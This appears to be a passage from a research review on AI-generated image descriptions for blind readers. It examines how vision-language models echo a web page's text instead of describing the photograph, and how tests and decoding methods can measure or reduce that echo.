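| Ease of imagining the image | 3.33 | 4.08 |
| Plausibility | 3.27 | 3.75 |

All four differences were statistically significant. In the second task, each participant chose two images from websites that interested them, and this time the descriptions were labeled. Participants preferred the context-aware description for 16 of the 24 images (67%) and the context-free one for five.

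The participants' reasons make a strong case for using context. For a sofa listing, 10 of the 12 preferred the context-aware description, which focused on the sofa, to the context-free one, which also covered the curtains, rug and light from the window. The context-aware description called the upholstery chenille, while the context-free one called it velvet-like. The seller should know which fabric it is, though a photograph may not show it clearly.

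A participant who worked in the car industry chose a picture of two red cars. The context-free description identified them only as a Mercedes-Benz and a BMW. The context-aware description named the models, a Mercedes-AMG C 43 and a BMW M340i, and he called this description "way way better". Another participant found it easier to relate to people in a picture when the description used their names instead of "a man" and "woman".

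All 12 participants wanted to use the extension in the future, and eight thought the study's descriptions were clearly better than the ones they usually got. They estimated that about 30% of the images they came across online had alt text, and that at most a fifth of those were described adequately. Withholding context to stop descriptions from repeating the page would therefore take something useful from people who already get too little information about images.

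Participants also rated plausibility, or how likely they thought a description was to be true, and scored the context-aware descriptions about half a point higher. But the researchers' own check had found little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of description.

One participant said that he trusted a description more because some of its details were also on the web page. GPT-4V had received text from the page, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if the describer hadn't seen the page. The participant could not allow for this in the first task because he didn't know which description had used the page.

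The study can't show how much of the half point came from this kind of reasoning. Participants may also have found a description more plausible because it used the right terms or focused on the right object. But the same participant said he became less trusting as an outfit description grew more detailed, because he assumed the AI was making things up.

Mohanbabu and Pavel recognise that errors taken from a page may be more believable than other errors. Measuring this risk would require pages with false claims about their pictures.

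### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement should make a reader more confident only if the describer would have written something different had the post been false. If it would have mentioned the mayor's rescue anyway, its description is almost no evidence that the rescue happened.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a photograph shows the scene its post claims. An independent describer, which hasn't read the post, mentions the scene with a probability of 0.7 if the photograph shows it and 0.1 if it doesn't. All of these numbers are invented. If the describer mentions the scene, Bayes' rule gives:

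P(scene is there | mention) = (0.80 × 0.7) / (0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.58 ≈ 0.97

An echoing describer takes the scene from the post. It mentions the scene with a probability of 0.95 if the photograph shows it and 0.90 if it doesn't:

P(scene is there | mention) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81

The independent describer is seven times as likely to mention a scene that is there as one that isn't. The echoing describer is only about 1.06 times as likely, so its description should barely change what the reader believes about the image.

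A reader who mistakes a repetition of the page's text for an independent description will be 97% confident that the photograph shows the scene, when only 81% confidence is justified.

An echo also makes readers less likely to get a warning. The table below applies the same probabilities to 1,000 posts, 800 with photographs that show the claimed scene and 200 with photographs that don't. It adds a third describer that reads the post but also checks the photograph, and mentions the scene with probability 0.9 if it is there and 0.1 if it isn't.

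| Describer | Mentions a scene that is there | Mentions a scene that isn't there | Chance it is there after a mention | Chance it is there without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 560 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 97% | 57% |
| Echoing | 760 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 81% | 67% |
| Reads the post and checks the photograph | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 97% | 31% |

The independent describer leaves out the claimed scene for 180 of the 200 mismatched photographs, while the echoing describer leaves it out for only 20. A reader who noticed the omission would have a reason to doubt the post.

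The third describer does best. It uses the post to decide what to look for, so it misses fewer scenes that are in the photograph, and when it doesn't mention a scene, that is stronger evidence that the scene isn't there. Mohanbabu and Pavel designed their system to work this way, by matching phrases from the page to things in the image. In these numbers, reading the post does no harm as long as the describer can still leave out what the photograph doesn't show.

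All three describers could produce the same sentence about Mayor Reyes, so a reader can't tell from the wording which one wrote it. The reader would need to know how the describer works to decide how much to trust the sentence.

### How pictures end up with the wrong text

The 80% in the example is the chance that a picture matches its text, and it will vary with the kind of page. An editor with no photograph of the Eastmere dam may use an archive picture of an earlier flood. A plumber's website may advertise emergency repairs with a stock photo of a flooded kitchen its staff never visited. Someone updating a page may also attach the wrong file or swap two captions.

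Other people mismatch pictures deliberately, for example by posting a real photograph of a flood in another country and saying it shows Eastmere. Miscaptioned photographs are a familiar form of misinformation because they are easy to make. The picture needs no editing, so anyone who checks it for signs of forgery will find none.

Some mismatches are jokes or illustrations that sighted readers understand immediately. In one tweet from MacLeod's experiment, the Seattle Police Department announced the arrest of a bank robber who had abandoned a pair of pants. The attached picture showed a Shel Silverstein poem about someone who gets dressed for a dance and senses that something is missing. A blind reader given a description that repeated the tweet would have missed the joke.

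It is hard to say how common mismatches are. Neither MacLeod's team nor Mohanbabu and Pavel tried to measure this, and both chose their own examples. Collections of fact-checked posts could show what share of known misinformation uses miscaptioned photographs, but they wouldn't give the rate for ordinary pages, because fact-checkers choose posts that look suspicious or have spread widely. Half of the false posts in a collection could use miscaptioned photographs even if such photographs were rare on the web.

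The rate makes a large difference to the harm an echo can do. These figures use the same two describers with different starting probabilities:

| Chance of a match before the description | Justified after an independent mention | Justified after an echo |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 97% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 51% |

On a product page where nearly every picture shows what is for sale, a reader loses very little by mistaking a description that repeats the page's text for confirmation of it. Context also seemed especially helpful for shopping, and seven of Mohanbabu and Pavel's 12 participants specifically wanted context-aware descriptions there. After a disaster, when people may be sharing old flood photographs as new ones, the same mistake could leave a reader almost certain of a claim that is no more likely to be true than false.

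Sighted readers don't always catch false claims either. *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted misinformation into articles that combined text and charts. Between 62% and 86% of participants failed to detect it, depending on the story and on how the article connected its text to its charts. Linking or annotating the two seemed to help a little, but the overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

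A photograph of a woman beside a car is easier to read than a chart, so sighted people would probably do better with the Eastmere post. They can also look at the picture again if a reply raises doubts, whereas a blind reader who returns to the description will hear the same repetition of the surrounding text.

Other protections against misinformation may not reach blind readers equally well. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) argues that the measures researchers use to evaluate warnings neglect blind and visually impaired people. A warning that works in such an evaluation may therefore work less well with a screen reader. Reporting a post can also be difficult. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a study of moderation tools on Facebook and X, found that screen reader users often can't tell what a control does and have to find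 out by trial and error.

### How blind people check what AI tells them

Blind people who use AI descriptions know that the descriptions contain mistakes, and many have developed ways to find them. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people about this for *Misfitting With AI*. All the participants used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text and describes scenes through a phone's camera. Seven also used Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

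Participants often tested an app on something they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and rejected the result because it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Others relied on touch and sound. One could tell cans of beans from cans of corn by shaking them, and another knew from the feel of the packaging that an item identified as an "ice pop" was corn on the cob. A teacher checked the extension number of an office phone by calling it, and reached the school counselor instead.

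These checks work because they use information the app didn't provide. Most are useless for a photograph on a web page. Readers can't shake or touch anything in the Eastmere picture, and few will know the street. One interview participant cited picture descriptions as an example of a task to avoid because the results were hard to verify.

Participants also corrected errors by noticing what didn't make sense. One knew that a web address ending in "dot corn" should end in "dot com", and another worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos. This resembles the rule MacLeod's participant used for tweets. Checking for sense works well for misread letters, but it is unlikely to catch a description that repeats the post's text, because the description uses the words a reader would expect.

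Asking a sighted person is the most direct way to check a web photograph. A friend would need only a few seconds to say that the woman in the red coat was alone. But friends aren't always available. Participants mostly planned to ask for help when accuracy or security was important. In less important situations they asked when it was convenient, such as when an arriving driver could confirm the color of a shirt. Someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to ask about every picture.

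People also compared the results of several apps. When one participant photographed a room, one app reported a clock and another reported a hat. The disagreement was a useful warning, but it didn't show which app was right. Comparing apps helps catch a description that repeats the post only if the second app wasn't given the post's text. If both apps copied the mayor's name from the post, their agreement might make the reader more certain.

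A reader could get an independent description by giving the second app only the photograph, but this can be difficult. Mohanbabu and Pavel's participants said that their usual tools required them to download a web image first, which was tedious and sometimes impossible with a screen reader.

Questioning the same app is less reliable. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was actually a white cane, and the app still called it a hiking pole. But when the teacher told Be My AI that the extension number was wrong, it apologised. Because a model may repeat a mistake when challenged or simply accept the user's correction, its response is weak evidence of what the picture shows.

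Participants disagreed about whether confidence ratings would help. One thought that if software labelled a cat "10% rattlesnake", the rating would at least put the error in perspective. Another doubted that software could calculate its accuracy without the original to compare against. A third didn't want the ratings because they felt an app was either working or it wasn't.

### Who gets the blame for a mistake

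People who know that AI makes mistakes don't always suspect it when something goes wrong. In the interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants adjusted their trust to what was at stake, and one would not fully trust AI with medicine. But they often blamed less serious errors on their own camera angle or the lighting.

When the description of a photograph on a web page is inadequate, blind readers can't blame their own camera angle, but they may still blame something other than the software. The participant who thought the New York Times picture showed a tennis player added that he might have known who she was if he recognised tennis players. He seems to have blamed his own lack of knowledge for what the description left out.

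Amy Pavel later worked on making the software's mistakes easier to notice. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) built a system that has three models each describe an image three times. It summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree, or combines them in one text, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". "MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model, a group that includes VLMs.

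The team tested the system with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions. With the summary and the combined text, participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than with a single description. They also rated the models as less reliable, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing the variations. Even these regular users had apparently missed many of the problems when they had only a single fluent description.

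The nine descriptions came from an image and a prompt, without a web page. If all nine had also used the Eastmere post, most of them might have named Anna Reyes, and the summary would have reported strong agreement. The system could then make text repeated from the post more convincing. Disagreement among the descriptions could reveal the repetition only if at least some of them came from the photograph alone.

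Another way to encourage doubt is to let people explore a picture themselves. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier research on ImageExplorer, a system for examining an image by touch, layer by layer. Blind participants became more skeptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read AI-generated captions. The software can also misidentify what is under the reader's finger, but someone who explored the Eastmere photograph and found only one person would have good reason to ask where the residents were.

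## How to measure whether a description depends on the image

A tester can check whether a description's words came from the photograph or the post by changing one of the two and generating the description again. A blind reader can't tell from a single description. Few published evaluations run this test. Most score how closely each description matches something else, usually a human-written description or the image itself. Some of these scores reward descriptions for repeating the surrounding text.

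### Scores that reward copying

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr compare a description with a reference text that a person wrote for the same image. If the page's author wrote the reference, it probably shares names and claims with the rest of the page, so a system that copies the page will match it.

If the person who posted the Eastmere photograph had used the echo as its alt text, a system that produced the same echo would match the reference perfectly, and an accurate description of the woman in the red coat would score close to zero.

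*ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65% of the alt texts in a large set of English Wikipedia images are identical to the visible caption. For those, a program that copied the caption without using the image would get a perfect word-overlap score if the alt text were the reference. The study's raters found descriptions less useful when they repeated the caption.

### Ratings from 16 blind and low-vision people

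Some scores need no reference description. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* tested whether two of these scores match what readers value. The team placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles, drawn from a set of 17. One photograph of a church, for instance, appeared in the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Sighted crowdworkers wrote 272 descriptions for the 54 combinations.

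Sixteen blind and low-vision people then read the articles and rated 68 of the descriptions, with four people rating each description. They rated its overall quality, how well it helped them imagine the image, how relevant its information was, how much irrelevant information it added, and how well the image seemed to fit the article. Fifty-nine sighted people answered the same questions before seeing the image, then answered most of the questions again after seeing it.

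The two groups' ratings of overall quality correlated at about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the blind and low-vision participants, relevance predicted overall quality about as strongly as imaginability did (0.44 and 0.42 in a regression). If the article made no difference, imaginability alone should have been enough to predict overall quality.

The ratings of fit reveal the most about text echo. Before the sighted participants saw the image, their ratings correlated with the blind participants' at 0.82. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.67, so some sighted participants evidently changed their minds about whether the image fit the page. Blind participants had only the description to judge by, and a description that echoes the text would make almost any image seem to fit. Their ratings are the best evidence of what is useful to them, but someone who can see the image still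 has to check whether the description is accurate.

The first score was CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how similar an image and a description are. It averaged 0.73 for descriptions paired with the right image and 0.43 when the team shuffled the pairs, so it can usually detect a description of an entirely different scene. But it didn't correlate significantly with any of the ratings from either group. CLIPScore doesn't take the page as input, so it gives a description of a gazebo the same score in an article on gazebos as in one on sculptures, even if the photograph also contains a sculpture.

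The second score, SPURTS, uses only the description's wording, so it would give the Eastmere echo the same score whatever the photograph showed. It still correlated with the blind participants' overall ratings, mostly because both tended to be higher for longer descriptions.

Kapur and Kreiss later used the same 68 descriptions and ratings to test BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, a word-overlap score that also accepts synonyms. They scored each description against the others that people had written for the same image in the same article. Every score correlated more strongly with the sighted ratings than with the blind ones. Length may be part of the reason, since none of the scores correlated with it and the sighted participants did not prefer longer descriptions. The sample is small and all from Wikipedia, but the results give developers a reason not to assume that a higher BLEU score means a better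 description for blind readers.

### Giving the page to the metric

An obvious repair is to let the metric use the page as well. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* tried this with CLIPScore. Let d, i and c be the lists of numbers (vectors) that CLIP produces for the description, the image and the context, and let a hat mark a vector scaled to length 1:

score = d̂ · c + d · (î − ĉ)

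The first term raises a description's score for resembling the page, and the second raises it for capturing what the image adds to the page. The correlation with blind participants' overall ratings rose from below 0.08 to 0.20, and the correlation with the overall ratings of sighted participants who had seen the image rose from 0.14 to 0.33.

Writing |d| and |c| for the lengths of the vectors, the formula can be rearranged:

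score = |d| (d̂ · î) + (|c| − |d|) (d̂ · ĉ)

The first part is the ordinary similarity between description and image, multiplied by |d|. The second part raises the score of a description that resembles the page if the context's vector is longer than the description's, and lowers it if the context's vector is shorter. Neither part measures whether the image supports the words the description shares with the page, so a description that repeats the page can score higher for being relevant.

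Kreiss and colleagues tested this metric and several others with ten checks, each changing a description, its image or its page in a way that should lower the score. In one check, they swapped the pages. The context-aware version of CLIPScore gave a lower score for only 43.9% of the test descriptions, and for 48.8% after further training on the checks and on human ratings. For Frozen, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the description given the image and the page, the share rose from 58.5% to 65.9% with training. These percentages come from about 40 descriptions, so a few cases could change them noticeably.

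Another check replaced the names in descriptions with plausible alternatives. CLIPScore with context fell 76.2% of the time before the extra training, and Frozen's score fell 85.7% of the time. Treating these as better results assumes that the original name was right. A metric could pass the check by giving a higher score to whichever name also appears on the page, and it would then score "Anna Reyes" above "a different woman".

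When the team repeated a description word for word, the description's Frozen score never fell, because repeated text is easy to predict. Metrics like Frozen may similarly favor a description that echoes the surrounding text, because the page makes it easy to predict.

Newer work hasn't closed this gap. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, measure how specific a description is by checking whether CLIP can use it to pick out the right image from 5,000. Their measure doesn't use the page, and they warn that it can't replace checks for invented details. *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation* (2025) prompts a language model to judge whether alt text considers the surrounding content and avoids repeating it. A model following that prompt might mark down the Eastmere echo, but it could equally mark down a true statement that the post had already made.

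### A swap test in four conditions

A swap test avoids these problems by measuring what changes in the output when one input changes. The tester generates a description for each page under four conditions:

| Condition | Eastmere version | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | The photograph with its own post | How the system behaves in ordinary use | Whether it checked a correct claim or copied it |
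| Same image, another page's text | The photograph with a post about a fire chief rescuing drivers in Norwick | Which claims change with the text | How often real pages have the wrong picture |
| Same text, another image | The Eastmere post with a photograph of an empty, dry road | Whether the description changes with the picture | Whether an unchanged statement is an echo, if both pictures support it |
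| Text with a blank image | The Eastmere post with a plain gray rectangle | What the system writes when the text is its only source | How it weighs the text against a real photograph |

If the description of the woman in the red coat now names the fire chief, the name can only have come from the new post. If the system still writes "Mayor Anna Reyes helps residents" for the picture of the empty road, it is not using the picture for that claim. Given the gray rectangle, a good system should report that it can't see anything to describe. A system that does so may still repeat the post's text for other pictures, because noticing that a picture is blank is much easier than noticing that nobody in it is being helped.

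The tester should keep the model, prompt and settings the same throughout. A model can still word its description differently from one run to the next, so the tester should generate the original description at least twice to learn how much it varies when nothing has changed.

Research preprints seem to include no swap test of context-aware alt text except Srivatsan and colleagues' comparison with random tweets. Researchers have run parts of such a test on other tasks, and their results help in designing a full one.

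*Beyond Words Alone* (2026) used the third condition for translation, giving models an image from a different example. On the two kinds of text for which images helped, the right image raised the average score by 0.297 and 0.232, while a random image lowered it by 0.005 and 0.077. The gain therefore came from what the images showed rather than from merely having an image in the input.

Blank and swapped images can affect a model differently. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models rated words for qualities such as concreteness, and mismatched photographs generally caused larger errors than a white image or no image. Testing with only blank images would miss any extra errors that a misleading photograph causes.

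The choice of false text can matter even more. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, kept each image and question fixed and changed only a sentence of accompanying text. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on 499 pictures of odd scenes when Google's Gemini wrote the false sentence, but 68.0% on 100 of those pictures when GPT-4o wrote it. They also found that vaguer false sentences did much less harm than detailed ones.

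Text from real pages is therefore safer than text that a single model generated for the purpose. Some of the text should also closely match the image, because Deng and colleagues found that models followed text more often when it seemed relevant. For example, the Norwick post could easily describe the street in the flood photograph, whereas a cake recipe would be easy to ignore.

The order in which a model receives its inputs may also affect its output. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) controls for this by presenting every conflicting pair twice, once with the text first and once with the image or recording first, and changing nothing else. An alt text system normally has a fixed input order, which a swap test should keep. Anyone comparing two systems should check that a difference in input order doesn't explain the result.

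### Labelling each statement

A whole description can be partly right, so the tester splits it into short statements and checks each one twice, against the image and against the text that the system received. The possible results are support from the image only, the text only, both, or neither. These are some statements that a system might make about the original Eastmere pair:

| Statement | Image | Post | Result |
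|---|---|---|---|
| The woman wears a red coat | Shows it | Doesn't mention it | Image only |
| She is helping residents | Contradicts it | Supports it | Text only: echo |
| A dam has failed | Doesn't show it | Supports it | Text only: echo |
| The place is Eastmere | Can't settle it | Supports it | Text only: undecidable name |
| A dog is sitting in the car | Doesn't show it | Doesn't mention it | Neither: ordinary hallucination |

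If the post had mentioned the flooded street, both the image and the post would support the statement "The street is flooded." It might have come from either one, and only the swapped conditions can help to tell which.

The separate label for names and places needs a strict rule that excludes events. A photograph can't show whether a dam has failed or whether the town is Eastmere, but a description that says people are fleeing a dam failure presents the failure as part of the scene. Names and places get their own label because readers often want them and the page is often right about them, but a picture can rarely confirm them. Counting every one as an error would penalize a system for repeating a correct caption.

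Some automated evaluations penalize plausible claims that the judging model can't verify. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses a judging prompt that treats such claims as mild hallucination, worth 2 to 4 points on a 10-point penalty scale. A correct name taken from a caption could then receive the same penalty as a slightly wrong visual detail.

### Calculating the echo rate

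The echo rate is the share of statements that the text supports and the image contradicts or fails to show, leaving out undecidable names and places:

echo rate = echoed statements / all statements

Suppose a tester pairs each of 50 images with the text of another page and gets descriptions containing 300 statements in total. The new text supports 60 statements that the image contradicts or doesn't show, so the echo rate is 60 / 300, or 20%. Another 45 statements give names or places from the new text that no one can confirm or rule out from the image. The tester reports these separately, as 15% of all statements.

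In this condition, the tester knows that nearly all of the 45 names must be wrong because they came from a page about something else, though the label doesn't record this. Adding them to the echoes would give 105 / 300, or 35%. But the same kind of name might be right on the original pages, so the two figures should stay separate. Separate figures also distinguish a system with an echo rate of 20% and no borrowed names from one that has the same echo rate but also borrows names.

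The 20% also doesn't measure how many readers an echo would affect. The 60 statements could come from 10 very bad descriptions or be spread across all 50. If 20 of the 50 descriptions contained at least one, the share of affected descriptions would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The number of pages limits the precision, because statements in the same description tend to be wrong together. Fifty pages are enough to find a serious problem but too few to rank two similar systems.

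A system can get an echo rate of zero by writing "A photograph" every time. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with a similar problem by counting both the claims that the image contradicts and the important facts that the caption leaves out, across 160 images. If contradicted claims fall while omissions rise, the captions may only have become more cautious. A swap test also needs to count omissions, for example how many descriptions fail to mention that the woman is alone in a flooded street.

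### Using a model as the judge

People can label 300 statements in a day or two, but a company testing thousands of pages will want a model to do it. Older automatic checks can do only part of this work. According to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the CHAIR score compares the objects named in a caption with a fixed list of objects in the image, and ALOHa uses a language model to check objects outside that list. Object checks might catch an invented dog, but they are little help with an action like "fleeing" or a name like "Anna Reyes".

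A VLM can judge full sentences, but it may also rely on the surrounding text instead of the image. If the judge receives the Eastmere post along with the photograph, the post could lead it to accept that the woman is helping someone. It is safer to have one judge check the statement against the image alone and another check it against the page's text alone.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives some support for this separation, although it tested article summaries and used no images. A model judging whether sentences were faithful to an article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 (chance is 0.5) when it had the article. With only a reference summary, it scored about 0.55, no better than with neither. With both, it scored about 0.62, so adding the reference removed most of the benefit of the article. A model judging whether an image supports a description should likewise receive the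 image itself, and adding a reference description could make its judgments less accurate.

People should still check a sample of the model's labels across more than one type of picture. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) found that captioning models made more errors on illustrations and on images containing text, so results from news photographs alone may not apply to diagrams or screenshots.

### Estimating how much each input contributed

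Attribution measures estimate how strongly the text and the image each influenced a model's words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) used Shapley values in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pieces of the input, and the result is the probability of the model's next word.

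A simplified example treats the whole post as one player and the whole photograph as another. Suppose the probability of "fleeing" is 0.05 with neither, 0.60 with only the post, 0.02 with only the photograph, and 0.55 with both. The post's Shapley value is the average of what it adds without the photograph and what it adds with it:

post = ½ [(0.60 − 0.05) + (0.55 − 0.02)] = 0.54

photograph = ½ [(0.02 − 0.05) + (0.55 − 0.60)] = −0.04

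The two values add up to 0.50, which is the full rise from 0.05 to 0.55. To get the text's share, the method drops the minus sign and divides 0.54 by 0.58, which gives 93%. The other 7% counts as the image's contribution, although the photograph made "fleeing" less likely.

The real calculation covers every word and every patch of the image. With so many pieces there are far too many combinations to try, so the researchers tested a random selection. They repeated this for each word of the output and averaged the results. These are the figures for 100 questions about everyday photographs:

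| Model | Correct answers | Text share when answering | Text share when explaining the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% |

All four models relied mainly on text, and all used the image more when explaining an answer than when giving it. But the text includes the question and the instructions, and a model can't answer "What color is the car?" without reading the question, however well it uses the picture. That is how mPLUG-Owl3 could have a text share of 85% and still get 86% of the answers right. These shares aren't comparable with the text preference ratio, which counts answers when the image and the text disagree.

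For alt text, a tester would need to separate the post's text from the prompt. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) presents a version of the method that allows any grouping of the input, and uses it to divide multiple-choice tests into video, question and answer options. The same approach could treat the prompt, the post's text and the photograph as three groups.

Even then, a high share for the post wouldn't prove that the model had echoed it. A model depends on the text for a name just as much when it correctly takes Grace Hopper's from a caption as when it wrongly takes Anna Reyes's from a post. The calculation is also slow. Parcalabescu and Frank report that a related measure built on the same values took about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models on a single graphics processor.

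Attention, the weight a model gives each piece of its input as it processes the rest, takes less work to measure, but the result depends heavily on how researchers add it up. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of exam-style questions, *When Language Overrules* (2025) reports that an index of text dominance rose from 2.26 in the early layers to 33.10 in the late layers, even though the image received 54.4% of the attention in those late layers. These figures can both be true if the index compares attention per token, since an image usually takes up far more tokens than a question. Someone could cite the first figure as evidence that the model neglects the image and the second as evidence that it doesn't, but neither would settle whether the image supports a particular statement.

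## Ways to reduce repetition of the text, and what each costs

A developer whose system has a high echo rate can start by changing the input, as Mohanbabu and Pavel did when they filtered the page's text and replaced names with letters. But filtering can't establish which names are right, and removing all the text would take away details that blind readers want. Developers can also keep the text and try to limit what the model takes from it.

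### Telling the model to look at the picture

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Deng and colleagues told models to focus on either the text or the image, and compared how often they followed false or irrelevant text. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average text preference ratio was 16.8% with "focus on text" and 14.2% with "focus on image", a difference of only 2.6 percentage points.

When the text was false, the instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photographs from 28.69% to 34.27%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.79% to 54.78%. It barely reduced accuracy when the text was true. But LLaVA-NeXT-7B had answered 79.45% of the questions correctly without any added text, so the instruction recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the false text. The prompts already warned that the text might contain errors, and the instruction might help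 more without that earlier warning.

Newer models don't respond consistently either. In *BUZZY*, Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs on multiple-choice questions with an instruction to rely on visual evidence. Average accuracy rose for two models and fell for three, with the largest drop for Qwen3.5-4B, from 53.45% to 49.42%. Before relying on such an instruction, a developer should run a swap test with and without it.

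A prompt for alt text also needs to be more precise than "focus on the image", because the surrounding text should still influence which details the description includes. The prompt could tell the model to use that text only to choose which visible details to describe. The model would still have to follow this rule while reading, for example, a post that says the mayor is helping residents.

### Describing the picture before reading the page

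A system can reduce repetition by working in two steps. First, the model receives only the photograph and lists what it shows. Then it receives the list and the post, and may reorder, reword or drop items, but may not add new claims about what the photograph shows.

For the Eastmere photograph, the first step might produce four statements: the street is flooded, a woman stands beside a parked car, she is wearing a red coat, and nobody else is in view. The post can then affect the description in these ways:

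| Part of the post | What it may change | What it may not add |
|---|---|---|
| "a dam failure" | The flood comes first | A dam has failed |
| "helping residents flee" | The description keeps the detail that she is alone | She is helping residents |
| "Mayor Anna Reyes" | The description can say that her identity is unclear | The woman is Mayor Reyes |
| "in Eastmere" | Nothing | The street is in Eastmere |

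The resulting description might read, "Floodwater covers a street. A woman in a red coat stands alone beside a parked car. The photo does not show who she is."

The model makes the first list before it receives the post, so the list can't copy from the post, though it can contain mistakes. The second step can still introduce copied text. In the ConText-VQA experiment, models often abandoned correct answers when given arguments against them, so the system should compare the finished description with the list and remove anything that isn't on the list.

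That comparison involves only two texts. Asking a VLM to check the finished description against the photograph is less reliable, especially for actions, such as "She is helping residents." *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compared such checks by Qwen3-VL-30B with human judgments on 816 decisions. The model agreed with people in 80.3% of cases that changed an object or attribute, but in only 55.8% of cases that changed an action or swapped who did it.

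The extra step takes time and money, but its main drawback is missed details. Without the tweet's text, a model may mistake election flyers for books, as in Srivatsan and colleagues' example, or overlook the bell on a dog's collar. The system could recover some of these details by turning the page's claims into questions and having a model answer them from the photograph.

The wording of those questions matters a great deal. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called HalluScope. Its questions are about objects that are plausible in a picture but absent from it, chosen using statistics on which objects often appear together. For a picture of a baseball batter without a cap, one question is whether the image contains a baseball cap. Another is what logo appears on the cap, which assumes that there is one.

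These are the results for one of the benchmark's two sets of 3,000 images:

| Model | Recognised a present object | Correctly said a plausible object was absent | Rejected the false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

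Every model did better when the question left open whether the object was there. For Eastmere, the system should ask "Is anyone else in the picture?" rather than "How many residents is she helping?" Even neutral questions produced wrong answers 13% to 45% of the time, so each question brings back some of the risk that the first step removed.

Mohanbabu and Pavel's system also wrote an initial description before it searched the page's text, but it could add phrases from the page afterwards. Their test did not isolate the effect of describing the image first, and HalluScope doesn't measure it either, so it is unknown how much the two-step method would lower the echo rate.

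### Subtracting what the model would write without the picture

A developer can also change how the model chooses each word. Before a VLM assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a raw score called a logit. Contrastive decoding calculates these logits twice, with and without the photograph, and combines them:

score = (1 + a) × logit with image − a × logit without image

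The prompt includes the page's text both times, so only the photograph differs. The setting a controls how strong the correction is, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

The table uses invented logits for the Eastmere photograph and post. It compares "fleeing" with "standing" as the next word at one point in the description, and "Reyes" with "woman" at another.

| Word | Logit with image | Logit without image | Score when a = 1 |
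|---|---|---|---|
| fleeing | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| standing | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Reyes | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| woman | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

With the correction, the model writes "standing" and "woman" instead of "fleeing" and "Reyes". The rationale for the method, given in *MAD* (2026), is that a word the image supports usually has a much higher logit with the image than without it, while a hallucinated word has similar logits in both cases. Here, the photograph raises the logit for "standing" by 1.8 and lowers the one for "fleeing" by 0.4.

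The correction removes the name even if the name is right, because the rule applies to every word taken from the text. If a caption correctly identified the woman in the red coat, a reader who wanted to know her name would not find it in the corrected description.

A weaker correction could keep the name. In this example, "standing" scores higher than "fleeing" once a exceeds about 0.09, and "Reyes" scores higher than "woman" until a reaches about 0.59, so at a = 0.5 the model would correct the verb and keep the name. But a post that named the wrong woman could produce the same logits, and the model would then keep the wrong name. The useful range of a would also differ from one picture to the next.

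Contrastive decoding also works only if the photograph already affects the model's output. If a model ignores the photograph, its logits are the same with and without it, and the correction cancels out: (1 + a)x − ax = x. The method may therefore be unable to repair the worst cases of text echo. *SDGBiasBench* (2026) gives a related explanation for why its own method sometimes produced only small gains. When a model's prediction from the full input was already close to its prediction from text, the correction was weak and more sensitive to noise.

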